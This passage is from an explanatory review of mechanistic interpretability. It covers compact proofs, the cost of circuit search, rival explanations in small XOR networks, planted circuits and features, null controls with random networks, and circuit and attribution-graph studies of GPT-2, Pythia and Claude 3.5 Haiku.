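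Gross and colleagues studied small transformers that pick out the largest of several numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 9, there are 10,000 possible inputs. A verifier that runs all of them finds the exact accuracy, while one that does no computation can guarantee only 0 per cent. If the explanation is that the network attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output, a verifier can check the attention part by comparing the 45 possible pairs of different numbers.

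The parts of a network that an explanation leaves out can make it impossible to prove that the network gives the right answer. Suppose the explained part favours the right answer by 5 points, and three unexplained parts can each shift the result by up to 2. In practice the three shifts may nearly always cancel out, but a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they add up to 6 and the network gives a wrong answer. If each shift were at most 1, the right answer would still lead by at least 2 points in the worst case.

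Gross and colleagues found that understanding the network better allowed shorter proofs, and that the tightness of the guarantee could be used to measure how faithful an explanation is. But small unexplained errors that accumulate, as in the example, were a major obstacle. They could not shorten the part of the proof about what the network copies by much, and they learned nothing fundamentally new about the network from the proofs. They suggest that later work might replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behavior. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite two further papers that use compact proofs, from 2024 and 2025, and expect only explanations that trace causes to generally give useful guarantees.

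Compact proofs also offer an answer to the triviality objection. An explanation that depends on recognising each input separately saves the verifier no work, because the verifier still has to check every input. But the method needs an exactly defined task, and it is hard to see what a proof of accuracy would mean for a conversation.

### The cost of finding a circuit

All these tests start from a proposed explanation, and finding one can take a lot of computation. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham analyzed the difficulty of this search in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), using complexity theory, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets larger.

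A network with 100 components has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) subsets of components, and any of them could be the circuit. A computer testing a billion subsets per second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all, and each extra component would double that time.

Checking a single circuit can be just as hard. One claim to check is that a circuit gives the same output as the whole network on every input. Simple units can compute "and", "or" and "not", so for any logical formula there is a network that outputs "yes" exactly when the formula is true. A circuit that keeps only an output unit, and always outputs "no", matches this network on every input only if the formula can never be true. A fast method for checking circuits would therefore also quickly decide whether any formula can be true. This is the satisfiability problem, and most computer scientists believe that no method solves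 it quickly in every case.

This argument is about the worst case. The networks that training produces may be much easier to analyse, as the symmetry network was, and researchers can make the search easier still by training networks with few connections, as Gao and colleagues did. They can also test a sample of inputs rather than make a claim about every input, as nearly all studies of language models do.

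Practical search methods avoid trying every subset. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) introduces CircuitLasso, a method whose computation grows roughly with the square of the number of places in the network that it considers. Doubling the number of places from 100 to 200 roughly quadruples the computation, whereas the number of possible subsets rises from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2²⁰⁰. The circuit a fast search returns may not be the smallest or the only one that would pass, so researchers have checked such methods on networks whose workings they already know.

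## Controlled experiments on small, known and random systems

A large language model has far too many candidate circuits for anyone to check whether only one would pass the usual tests. In a network with a handful of units, researchers can try them all. They can also build a network that implements an algorithm they have chosen and see whether an interpretability method recovers it. Or they can apply the method to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, and see whether they still get an explanation.

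### Every explanation of an XOR network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the field's own tests ever single out one explanation. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data leave only one possible value for it. If all we know about two numbers is that they add up to 10, they are not identifiable, because 3 and 7 fit as well as 4 and 6. Similarly, an explanation of a network is identifiable if no incompatible explanation meets the same standards. Two explanations are incompatible if they are meant to explain the same behaviour in the same form, but name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

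The main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output. That makes 18 connections, so there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 ways to choose which to keep and which to delete, few enough for a computer to test them all.

Méloux and colleagues tried the two strategies that interpretability researchers use. The first is to find a circuit and then interpret it. They found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly on their own. They then counted low activations as 0 and high ones as 1, and looked for ways to read each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or". Each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations on average, which makes about 45,500 across all 85.

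The second strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for a part of the network that carries it out. For example, XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". For each candidate algorithm, Méloux and colleagues searched for groups of units that could hold its intermediate values, and tested them by swapping values between inputs. They tried only two algorithms on this network, and both had perfect mappings. In total they found 159 perfect minimal mappings, not counting any mapping already contained in a broader one.

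### How one unit can be two gates

For one circuit, in another network of the same design, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations. The list shows where the large numbers come from. The second unit in the circuit's second hidden layer has three levels of activation, so there are two places to divide high from low:

| Inputs | Activation of the unit | Divided at 0.777 | Divided at 0.987 |
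|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1 | Below 0.777 | 0 | 0 |
| Both 0 | Between 0.777 and 0.987 | 1 | 0 |
| One of each | Above 0.987 | 1 | 1 |

With the lower division, the unit indicates that the inputs are not both 1, and with the higher one, that they differ. The first unit in the same layer also has three levels. On one interpretation of the circuit, the first unit indicates that the inputs match and the output unit inverts this value. On another, the second unit indicates that the inputs differ and the output unit copies this value. Both interpretations fit the activations for all four possible inputs.

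A single intervention could rule out at least one of these two interpretations. Changing the second unit alone should change the answer if the output unit copies that unit, but not if it only reverses the first unit. Four of the 24 interpretations differ even less. They assign different gates to the output unit, but these gates give different outputs only for combinations of values that no ordinary input produces.

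The figure of 45,500 therefore overstates how many substantially different explanations the network has. But the 159 mappings had already passed intervention tests, so stricter testing reduced the number of explanations, though not to one.

### Larger networks and more tasks

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on networks with two to five units in each hidden layer, trained on various logic gates. The median number of explanations from the circuit-first strategy rose from 38 to 910,000, even though they skipped the larger circuits to save computation. With the algorithm-first strategy it rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

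By contrast, the number of explanations fell as networks with three units per layer learned more gates at once, from one to four. Adding a fifth or sixth gate made no further significant difference. A network that learns more gates probably has fewer spare units that could support a rival explanation.

They also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s in MNIST images. It has 784 inputs and two layers of 128 units, then narrows to layers of three. They searched the narrow end and found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, it can continue into each of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209. The problem evidently persists with realistic data. The experiment is weaker evidence that it persists in larger networks, because the part they could search is about as small as the XOR network.

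### Whether a unique explanation is needed

One reply is that an explanation only has to help people predict and control a network, so having several that work is not a problem. Classical mechanics has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations, which start from different basic quantities but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is convenient.

Rival explanations of a network do not always make the same predictions, though. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a later paper by Méloux and others, gives a minimal example. The input is 0 or 1, units A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. If we delete either unit, the network still gives the right answers through the other. "The network works through A" and "the network works through B" therefore both pass the usual circuit test. Choosing the smaller circuit doesn't help, because each has one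 unit. But someone who believed the first explanation might delete A to switch the behaviour off, and it would continue through B. The reply is sound for uses that the tests cover, but people who want to control a network often need to go beyond those uses.

In this example, stricter tests leave only one explanation. If we set A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but an explanation that includes only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the explanation that includes only A, so only the explanation with both units is left. More generally, if at least one explanation fits perfectly, adding interventions can reduce the number that do but never increase it. It is hard to know which interventions to add, because a backup route in a large network may be used only for certain inputs. Until somebody finds the right interventions, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends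 reporting every explanation that fits instead of choosing one arbitrarily.

Toy networks may also mislead. Large language models have far more units than the XOR networks but also far more tasks, and adding units and adding tasks had opposite effects on the counts, so the result for large models is hard to predict. Méloux and colleagues answer that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large networks has to show why. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) gives some direct evidence that it doesn't. It found alternative groups of neurons in pretrained language models, most often when the model's confidence in its answer was low.

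### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

Enumeration shows how many explanations pass a test, but to check whether a method finds the right one, researchers need a system whose workings they already know. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, chose the MOS 6502, the chip used in the Apple I computer and, in almost identical form, in an early Atari games console. Engineers understand it completely. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and uses it to control units that store or add numbers. These units are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

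Jonas and Kording had an accurate simulation of all 3,510 transistors in a microprocessor. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours", and used standard neuroscience methods to analyse the chip as it started each game.

They first removed one transistor at a time, as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The other 385 were necessary for some games but not all, because they perform simple operations, such as part of an addition, which happened to be essential for one game and not another. From the removals alone, one might wrongly conclude that the chip contains Donkey Kong transistors.

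Observation without intervention was also misleading. The activity of a few transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although they had no direct role in setting it. Another method tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict activity in another. It correctly indicated that the chip's registers affect its accumulator, where results of arithmetic go, but it missed the reverse effect when the chip ran Pitfall. A third method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing, but finding those signals does not explain how the chip computes anything.

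Jonas and Kording's chip study is strong evidence that complete access to a system is not enough to understand it, but weaker evidence against interpretability as researchers now practise it. They only removed transistors, without swapping their values between runs, and they used whole games instead of inputs that isolate one operation. They acknowledge that they might have learned more from removing transistors if the chip had been repeating a single piece of arithmetic. They also think that anyone who guessed the right structure could test it fairly easily, which favours starting from a candidate algorithm. But the number of candidates is enormous, and a trained network has no engineer's diagram to suggest one.

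### Networks with planted circuits

A microprocessor is not a neural network, so researchers have also built networks with known mechanisms. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler of the same name, which turns a readable program into the weights of a transformer. The resulting network needs no training, and its algorithm is known from the start.

Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a network to turn the weights of Tracr-compiled transformers back into programs. It reproduced more than 30 per cent of the test programs exactly, and more than 70 per cent of the programs it wrote behaved the same as the originals. Many of its programs thus differed from the originals but had the same behaviour. They may differ only in wording, or they may use different steps, in which case they misdescribe the mechanism.

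Compiled networks are also much tidier than trained ones, because most of their weights are zero and no features share units. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) made more realistic test cases by training ordinary-looking transformers to run a chosen algorithm. During training, they swapped corresponding values in the network and the algorithm, and adjusted the weights until the results matched.

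This was not enough by itself. Suppose one chosen part of the network should compute 3x + 2. That part may do so perfectly while two other parts contribute x and −x, which cancel out. Swapping values in the chosen part gives the right results, but changing only one of the other two parts still affects the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a penalty for any change in the output when they swapped values outside the planned circuit. They produced 86 networks this way, including one that performs a simplified version of indirect object identification, the task in the earlier example of Ana, Ben and the coin.

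They then tested five methods of finding circuits on 16 of the networks, scoring each by how well it ranked the circuit's connections above the others. ACDC, which removes connections one by one and keeps those that matter, did best. Edge attribution patching is faster because it estimates each connection's effect from gradients instead of removing it. The basic version did badly, but one that averages the gradients at several points did about as well as ACDC. ACDC also did clearly better than an older method called subnetwork probing. Earlier comparisons, which relied mostly on circuits that researchers had found by hand, had not shown a clear difference between those two.

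The ranking may partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues planted the circuits. Their training made the slopes very small, which could explain why the basic slope method did poorly. The known answer is also not entirely certain, because setting some components outside the circuit to zero affected the output, although researchers widely consider this kind of deletion unreliable. More importantly, the penalty removes the spare routes that gave the XOR networks so many explanations, so a method's success on the networks with planted circuits does not show that it works on networks with redundancy.

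### Planted features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test for features. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made artificial activations by adding up about 20 of them at a time. A sparse autoencoder should be able to recover the 3,200 directions, because the activations contain nothing else. They tested four types of autoencoder and set each to learn the correct number of features.

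When all the features were equally common, the TopK type recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three types recovered almost none, and one matched only 3 of the 3,200. Yet these three accounted for about 67 per cent of the variation in the activations, which researchers would usually consider fairly good. With so many directions in so few dimensions, different combinations can add up to nearly the same activation, so it is possible to reconstruct activations well without recovering the features that produced them.

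In a more realistic version, some features were much rarer than others. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three types recovered 7 to 9 per cent, although all four accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation. They mostly recovered the most common features. A list of features from a real language model could therefore omit rare ones with little effect on the reconstruction score.

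TopK probably succeeded in the simple version because it strictly limits how many features can be active at once, which leaves fewer alternative solutions. The method can evidently work when its assumptions match the system, but nobody knows the right number of features for a language model or how many should be active. The artificial features were also independent of one another, unlike real ones, but Korznikov and colleagues expect more realistic features to be harder to recover.

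### Explanations of networks that learned nothing

Researchers can remove what a large network has learned by randomizing its weights, even though they cannot plant all of its features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared trained Pythia networks, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, to versions with random weights. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on all of the networks and scored the resulting features with a common automatic method. In this method, one language model reads passages where a feature is active and describes what they have in common. A language model then uses the description to judge whether marks in other passages correctly show where the feature is active.

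In many cases, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained ones. The gap was wider in the smallest networks than in the largest. This fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a token a new random starting value in a trained network, so that "Tuesday" started as a different list of numbers every time. The scores fell almost to chance, which shows that the scoring method does not pass everything. In an ordinary random network, "Tuesday" always starts from the same numbers, and the random layers preserve much of that regularity. An autoencoder can therefore find a "Tuesday" feature that is easy to describe, even though the network has learned nothing about days of the week.

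Another measure, the variety of tokens that a feature responds to, did distinguish trained networks from random ones. Features from random networks tended to respond to one token or a few, while features in later layers of trained networks responded to a wider variety, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that a high average score does not show that the features came from learning. The result may also depend on the kind of data, since other researchers found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess networks than from random ones.

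Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. They worked mainly with Gemma 2, a language model with about two billion weights, and fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values while training the rest. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of a random starting direction. The scores of these partly random autoencoders were close to those of fully trained ones:

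| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Features that a language model can describe | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the last test, researchers intervene on the network by replacing the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". They then check whether the network places Paris in Japan while still giving French as its language. Surprisingly, such an edit can apparently succeed even when the features don't match anything the network learned. With tens of thousands of directions to choose from, some combination is likely to produce the intended change.

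However, the "partly random" directions can still adapt considerably, because they can turn by 37 degrees. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the score for editing facts fell to around 0.6, and reconstruction fell from 0.85 to 0.58. The comparison is a strong criticism of the scores but only weak evidence that autoencoders learn nothing.

### What a null control rules out

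*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where activity seemed to track the emotions in the photographs. This analysis tests thousands of places at once. If researchers test 10,000 places and accept any result that chance would produce one time in twenty, about 500 will pass even when there is no real signal. A statistical correction for the number of tests solves this problem.

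Random networks present a harder one, because what a probe finds in them can be well above chance. The text itself contains the information, and it survives the random layers. A researcher therefore has to compare the trained network with random networks as well as with guessing. This comparison is a null control, and one can express the result as

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

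If 3 out of 100 random networks match the trained one, the p-value is (3 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.04. If 20 match it, the p-value is about 0.21, and an untrained network could easily have produced the same finding.

Méloux and others applied this test to three findings from probes. In BERT, an older language model, probes at every layer could tell positive film reviews from negative ones far better than chance. But they didn't do significantly better at any layer than probes at the same layer of random networks, although the later layers came closer to a significant difference. Probes for parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, did better than those in random networks only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech, since much of it is already present in the individual words.

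For the third finding, they estimated the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia network. As a control, they randomised the layers but kept the trained token embeddings. A probe reached an R² of about 0.45 on the embeddings alone and about 0.38 after the random layers. By the end of the network, the trained layers did clearly better than the random ones. The network therefore builds on its geographic information as it processes a name, but comparing the probe only with guessing would have exaggerated how much.

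What a control can rule out depends on which parts of the network are randomised. Randomising everything tests whether a finding requires any training. Randomising everything except the starting values tests whether the later layers add anything to them. A partly trained network can help show when something appeared during training.

Passing the test does not show that the network uses this information, nor does it single out one explanation. The XOR networks had all learned their task, yet they still had many explanations. Failing the test doesn't prove anything about the network either, because a better method might find a difference the first one missed.

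### What carries over to large networks

Null controls carry over most directly to large networks, because they don't require a known answer. Researchers can randomise a network of almost any size, and when that takes too much compute they can reset one block of layers or rotate the activations at one point. The Pythia results suggest that automatic description scores need this control most in large networks, where the scores for trained and random networks were closest.

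Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that cannot find the circuit in one of their small networks, where the circuit is already known, will not give faithful results in a leading language model. This is reasonable as long as the failure does not come from something peculiar to the test, such as very small gradients. Success is weaker evidence that a method will work on a leading model, because each of their networks performs only one task and has few redundant paths.

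On this evidence, ACDC and the averaged slope method recover a circuit well when there is a single clear one. Sparse autoencoders recover known features only under favourable conditions. Probes and the usual autoencoder scores give positive results even when a network has learned nothing, so they need a control to support a claim about learning.

*Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) describes a way to control which components of a real language model produce a given behaviour. Researchers add small trainable components to the model and reserve some of them for that behaviour. Examples of the behaviour change only the reserved components, while all other examples can change any of the added ones. The researchers then switch off the reserved components and check that the behaviour stops. They then know that any circuit for the behaviour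 must lie among the reserved components, but not which of these it uses. They can therefore tell when a circuit search has selected components outside the reserved set, but not when it has selected the wrong ones within it.

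## Interventions in trained language models

Ordinary language models have no known circuit planted in them, so researchers who propose a circuit have no correct answer to check it against. They can only change the model's internal values and see whether the results match their predictions.

### The indirect-object circuit

GPT-2 small is a language model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer, "Mary", is the indirect object. One can find it by listing the names (Mary, John, John), dropping any name that occurs twice and giving the one that remains.

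A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and the difference between two logits determines how much more probable one token is than the other. On sentences from 15 templates, the right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average than the other name's. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name e³·⁵⁶, or about 35, times as probable as the other. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3 per cent of sentences.

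Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They replaced the signal that one head sends to another with its value on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and noted which replacements changed the logit difference. This led them to 26 heads in seven groups, of which three groups do the main work:

1. Duplicate token heads, at the second "John", attend to the first "John" and record its position.
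2. S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers the next group's attention away from "John".
3. Name mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

Two other groups of heads help detect the repeated name by a different route, and one group makes the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues also checked the label "name mover" against the heads' weights. If a name mover attended only to a given name, that name would be among its top five outputs more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

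The explanation covers only attention heads. Deleting all the MLPs after the first layer stops the network from doing the task, but Wang and colleagues left the MLPs' role to later work.

### How the circuit did in tests

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit alone by replacing the output of everything outside it, except the MLPs, with an average over the three-name sentences. The logit difference fell by 0.46 to 3.10, which is 87 per cent of the original. A simpler circuit without the backup and opposing heads came even closer, within 0.1 of the original. Matching the network's performance therefore doesn't show that a circuit includes everything the network uses.

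A stricter test deletes the same heads from the circuit and from the whole network. If the circuit then fails and the network still succeeds, the network must have other ways to do the task. The 26-head circuit did well when Wang and colleagues deleted random sets of heads or whole groups. But when they searched for the sets that made the circuit and the network differ most, they found gaps of up to 3.09 between the two logit differences, nearly as large as the original logit difference.

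Later papers raised doubts about the 87 per cent as well. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections, but their test kept whole heads, including connections that weren't part of the circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that scores for this circuit depend heavily on such choices. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced the search method ACDC, reported a logit difference of 3.24 for the circuit, which is 79 per cent of the network's 4.11. It also found that nine of the 26 heads were enough to do the task.

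An average can also hide differences between sentences. A circuit that gets as many sentences right as the network might still get different ones wrong. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) therefore examines whether the circuit explains the network's errors.

### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues deleted all three name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads copied the name instead, and the researchers called the eight most influential ones "backup name mover heads". They guessed that this ability came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Researchers have since observed similar compensation, called self-repair, in other language models.

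In many cases, though, the backup may not switch on. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) asked four language models whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed in one fact. In each model, one or two "core" neurons (units inside an MLP) accounted for 53 to 57 per cent of the preference for the right verdict.

Instead of only deleting the core's signal, Ahmad and colleagues changed it by degrees. They measured the change on a scale λ, where 1 is the normal signal, 0 is halfway between the values for the true and false statements, and −1 is the value for the opposite statement. Many other components' contributions to the right answer roughly followed a straight line:

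contribution = a + γ × λ

Suppose a = 1 and γ = −3. Normally λ is 1, so the component contributes −2, which counts against the right answer. If researchers remove the core's signal by setting λ to 0, the contribution rises to 1. The component follows the same rule in both cases, even though it looks as if it has started compensating for the lost signal. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight.

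Of the 81 components that the core could affect, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to three values of λ predicted the results at other values fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91. This favours a steady response over a switch, although other smooth curves might fit too. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the researchers could test this way followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. The rule explains several of the heads, but this doesn't show that all self-repair works this way.

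On either account, the 5 per cent drop greatly understates what the name mover heads normally contribute.

### How attribution graphs work

A single attention head may do many unrelated jobs, so the AI company Anthropic developed a method that traces features instead. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain the method, which produces a diagram called an attribution graph for one answer to one prompt. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model from 2024. It has six steps:

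1. **Train a replacement for the MLPs.** A second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, learns to reproduce the MLPs' outputs from a small number of active features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output there and at every later layer. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token.
2. **Fix the attention.** The researchers run the original network on the prompt and copy its attention patterns and rescaling factors into the replacement network.
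3. **Add error terms.** If the features add up to 4.2 where the original MLP produced 5.0, an error term supplies the missing 0.8.
4. **Calculate the connections.** A feature's input is now a sum of contributions from earlier features, error terms and the prompt's tokens. An earlier feature with an activation of 3 and a connection weight of 0.5 contributes 1.5.
5. **Simplify the graph.** A program removes about nine-tenths of the nodes, which reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about a fifth. The researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.
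6. **Intervene in the original network.** The researchers suppress or swap groups of features and check whether the effects match the graph.

The error terms make the replacement's output identical to the original's on that prompt, so this match is no evidence that the graph is right. Without the error terms, the best replacement for an 18-layer test network chose the same next token as the original in only half the cases. This test was harder than average because it included only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence.

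A replacement whose outputs perfectly match the original network's could still produce them by a different mechanism, which is why the last step matters. Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of deleting the first feature in the original network. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after an intervention, but the errors grew considerably over later layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for predicting a feature's immediate effects than for tracing a long chain of steps.

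### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition is a convenient test because researchers can check which of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 each feature responds to. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found two main parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, combining "about 36" with "about 60" to get "about 92". The other works out that the last digit is 5, using a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Together they give 95, the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5.

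The last-digit path works like a memorised addition table. One might expect the network to have a feature that detects a given sum directly, but a feature can't do this in one step. Suppose a feature responds whenever its input is above zero, and it should respond to 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 because both make 5. Each number makes its own separate contribution to the input, so

input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = input(1, 3) + input(2, 4)

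If both inputs on the left are above zero, at least one on the right must be too. The feature would therefore also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which don't make 5. The network needs an intermediate step, and the features for particular pairs of digits provide it.

Interventions largely confirmed the two paths. When the researchers reversed the features for "ends in 6", the tens digit stayed the same and Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. But reversing the features for "ends in 9" gave 91 instead of the 92 expected from adding 6 and 6. The graph correctly predicts which path an intervention will disturb, but not always the exact answer.

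The same features are active outside arithmetic problems. In a list of references, Haiku had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the right year is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. Replacing the "6 plus 9" features with "9 plus 9" features changed the prediction to 1998. This is strong evidence that the features carry out a step in addition and don't merely recognise sums written with a plus sign.

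When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it got 95, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph for this longer prompt didn't match that description and contained the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the network learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do them by a separate process.

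The evidence for the two paths is good, but the evidence that Haiku doesn't carry at all is weaker because the error terms may hide other routes to the same answer.

### How often attribution graphs succeed

Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, which they call "existence proofs" that certain mechanisms operate in certain contexts. They say that even in these cases, the findings capture a small fraction of the network's mechanisms. Because the published cases aren't a random sample, nobody can use them to estimate how common a mechanism is.

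Holding the attention patterns fixed causes some of the failures. When Haiku was asked to choose the year the Second World War ended, it correctly picked option B, 1945. The graph traced this mainly to the letter B in the prompt and to a feature active on the text just after it, but did not show how Haiku knew this option was right. Anthropic published a way to add explanations of attention to the graphs in July 2025, according to its *Transformer Circuits Thread*. Unusual text causes other failures. When a request to write malware was made in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace why Haiku refused.

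Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have since re-implemented the method, with free software for networks in the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The interpretability company Goodfire published a replication, *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*.

When Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Texas lead to the answer "Austin", alongside a more direct path from Dallas. *ADAG* (2026) describes later work that found a very similar two-step circuit in Llama 3.1 8B.

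A graph can still misrepresent the steps of a network's computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found that, in a small logical network with a known mechanism, the replacement could turn a chain of several steps into a sum of separate single steps while matching the network's outputs. The usual pressure to keep few features active encouraged this error.

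The best evidence that the network processes the Dallas prompt in two steps comes from an intervention. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features in the original network, it output "Sacramento".

### Different circuits for the same computation

When one circuit passes a test, a different circuit might have passed it too. Makou, Niu and colleagues investigated this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), using a simple copying task. Given a sequence such as A B C D … A B C, the network should continue with D. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common, and added a control set of mixed words. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia networks, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, and obtained 75 circuits.

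The network's circuits for rare and common words differed only slightly more than its circuits for words in the same frequency band, although it had at first seemed to use different circuits for the two. Makou and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections they share by the number that appear in either. In the largest network, this overlap averaged 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands, a real but small difference. If every circuit had 1,000 connections, two from the same band would share about 556 and two from different bands about 536.

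Makou and colleagues tested whether the connections found only for rare words did something special for rare words. If so, they shouldn't help much with common ones. The team started with the connections found in all five conditions and added those specific to one. The added connections improved accuracy in the other conditions 81 to 97 per cent as much as in their own. In every network except the smallest, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the full circuits' accuracy. Swapping internal values between runs on rare and common words also gave no reliable sign that the networks process them differently.

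These tests could have missed a real difference, so Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or use a memorised answer, depending on a cue. The same procedure correctly found two mechanisms in these models. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave results similar to those for copying.

The individual circuits weren't perfectly interchangeable. In the largest network, circuits found with rarer words got 92 per cent of the common-word sequences right, but circuits found with common words got only 72 per cent of the rarer-word sequences right. Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to size, since the rarer-word circuits were larger and contained most of the connections in the common-word circuits. There is good evidence that these networks copy rare and common words by the same mechanism, and that each run of ACDC returned a somewhat different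 part of it. The tests didn't cover differences between individual features or positions in the text.

Makou and colleagues also measured the problem that affected the early test of the indirect-object circuit. Keeping all the connections from each selected component, instead of only the selected connections, raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

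Researchers sometimes show that a group of neurons matters by changing them all at once. Goodfire removed 18 neurons related to *The Lion King* from a network with 32 billion weights. The network had correctly answered a riddle with "Scar", who kills the hero's father, but after the removal it answered "Simba", the hero. Removing 18 random neurons didn't have this effect.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, by Ömer Tekin Yavuz, examines how many of the neurons in such a group are necessary. Yavuz used three networks with 1 to 1.7 billion weights and two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" For each question, he chose 12 influential neurons, few enough to test all 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, and set them to the values they had on the first-step question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?"

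Changing all 12 neurons made the network prefer the first-step answer in 28 of 32 cases, while changing 12 random neurons never did. Changing only a few of the 12 was often sufficient. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that worked had four neurons in one network, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preferred answer, so a paper could have reported either subset as the neurons responsible.

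Such alternatives existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the network's output initially favored the right answer by a small margin, but in only 4 of the 13 where the margin was large. Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and large after seeing some of the data, so this pattern needs to be tested on new data.

In another experiment, a group of neurons passed the usual checks but still had little to do with the question. A network with 600 million weights answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the network's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons had a similar effect on rephrased questions and on ten new ones.

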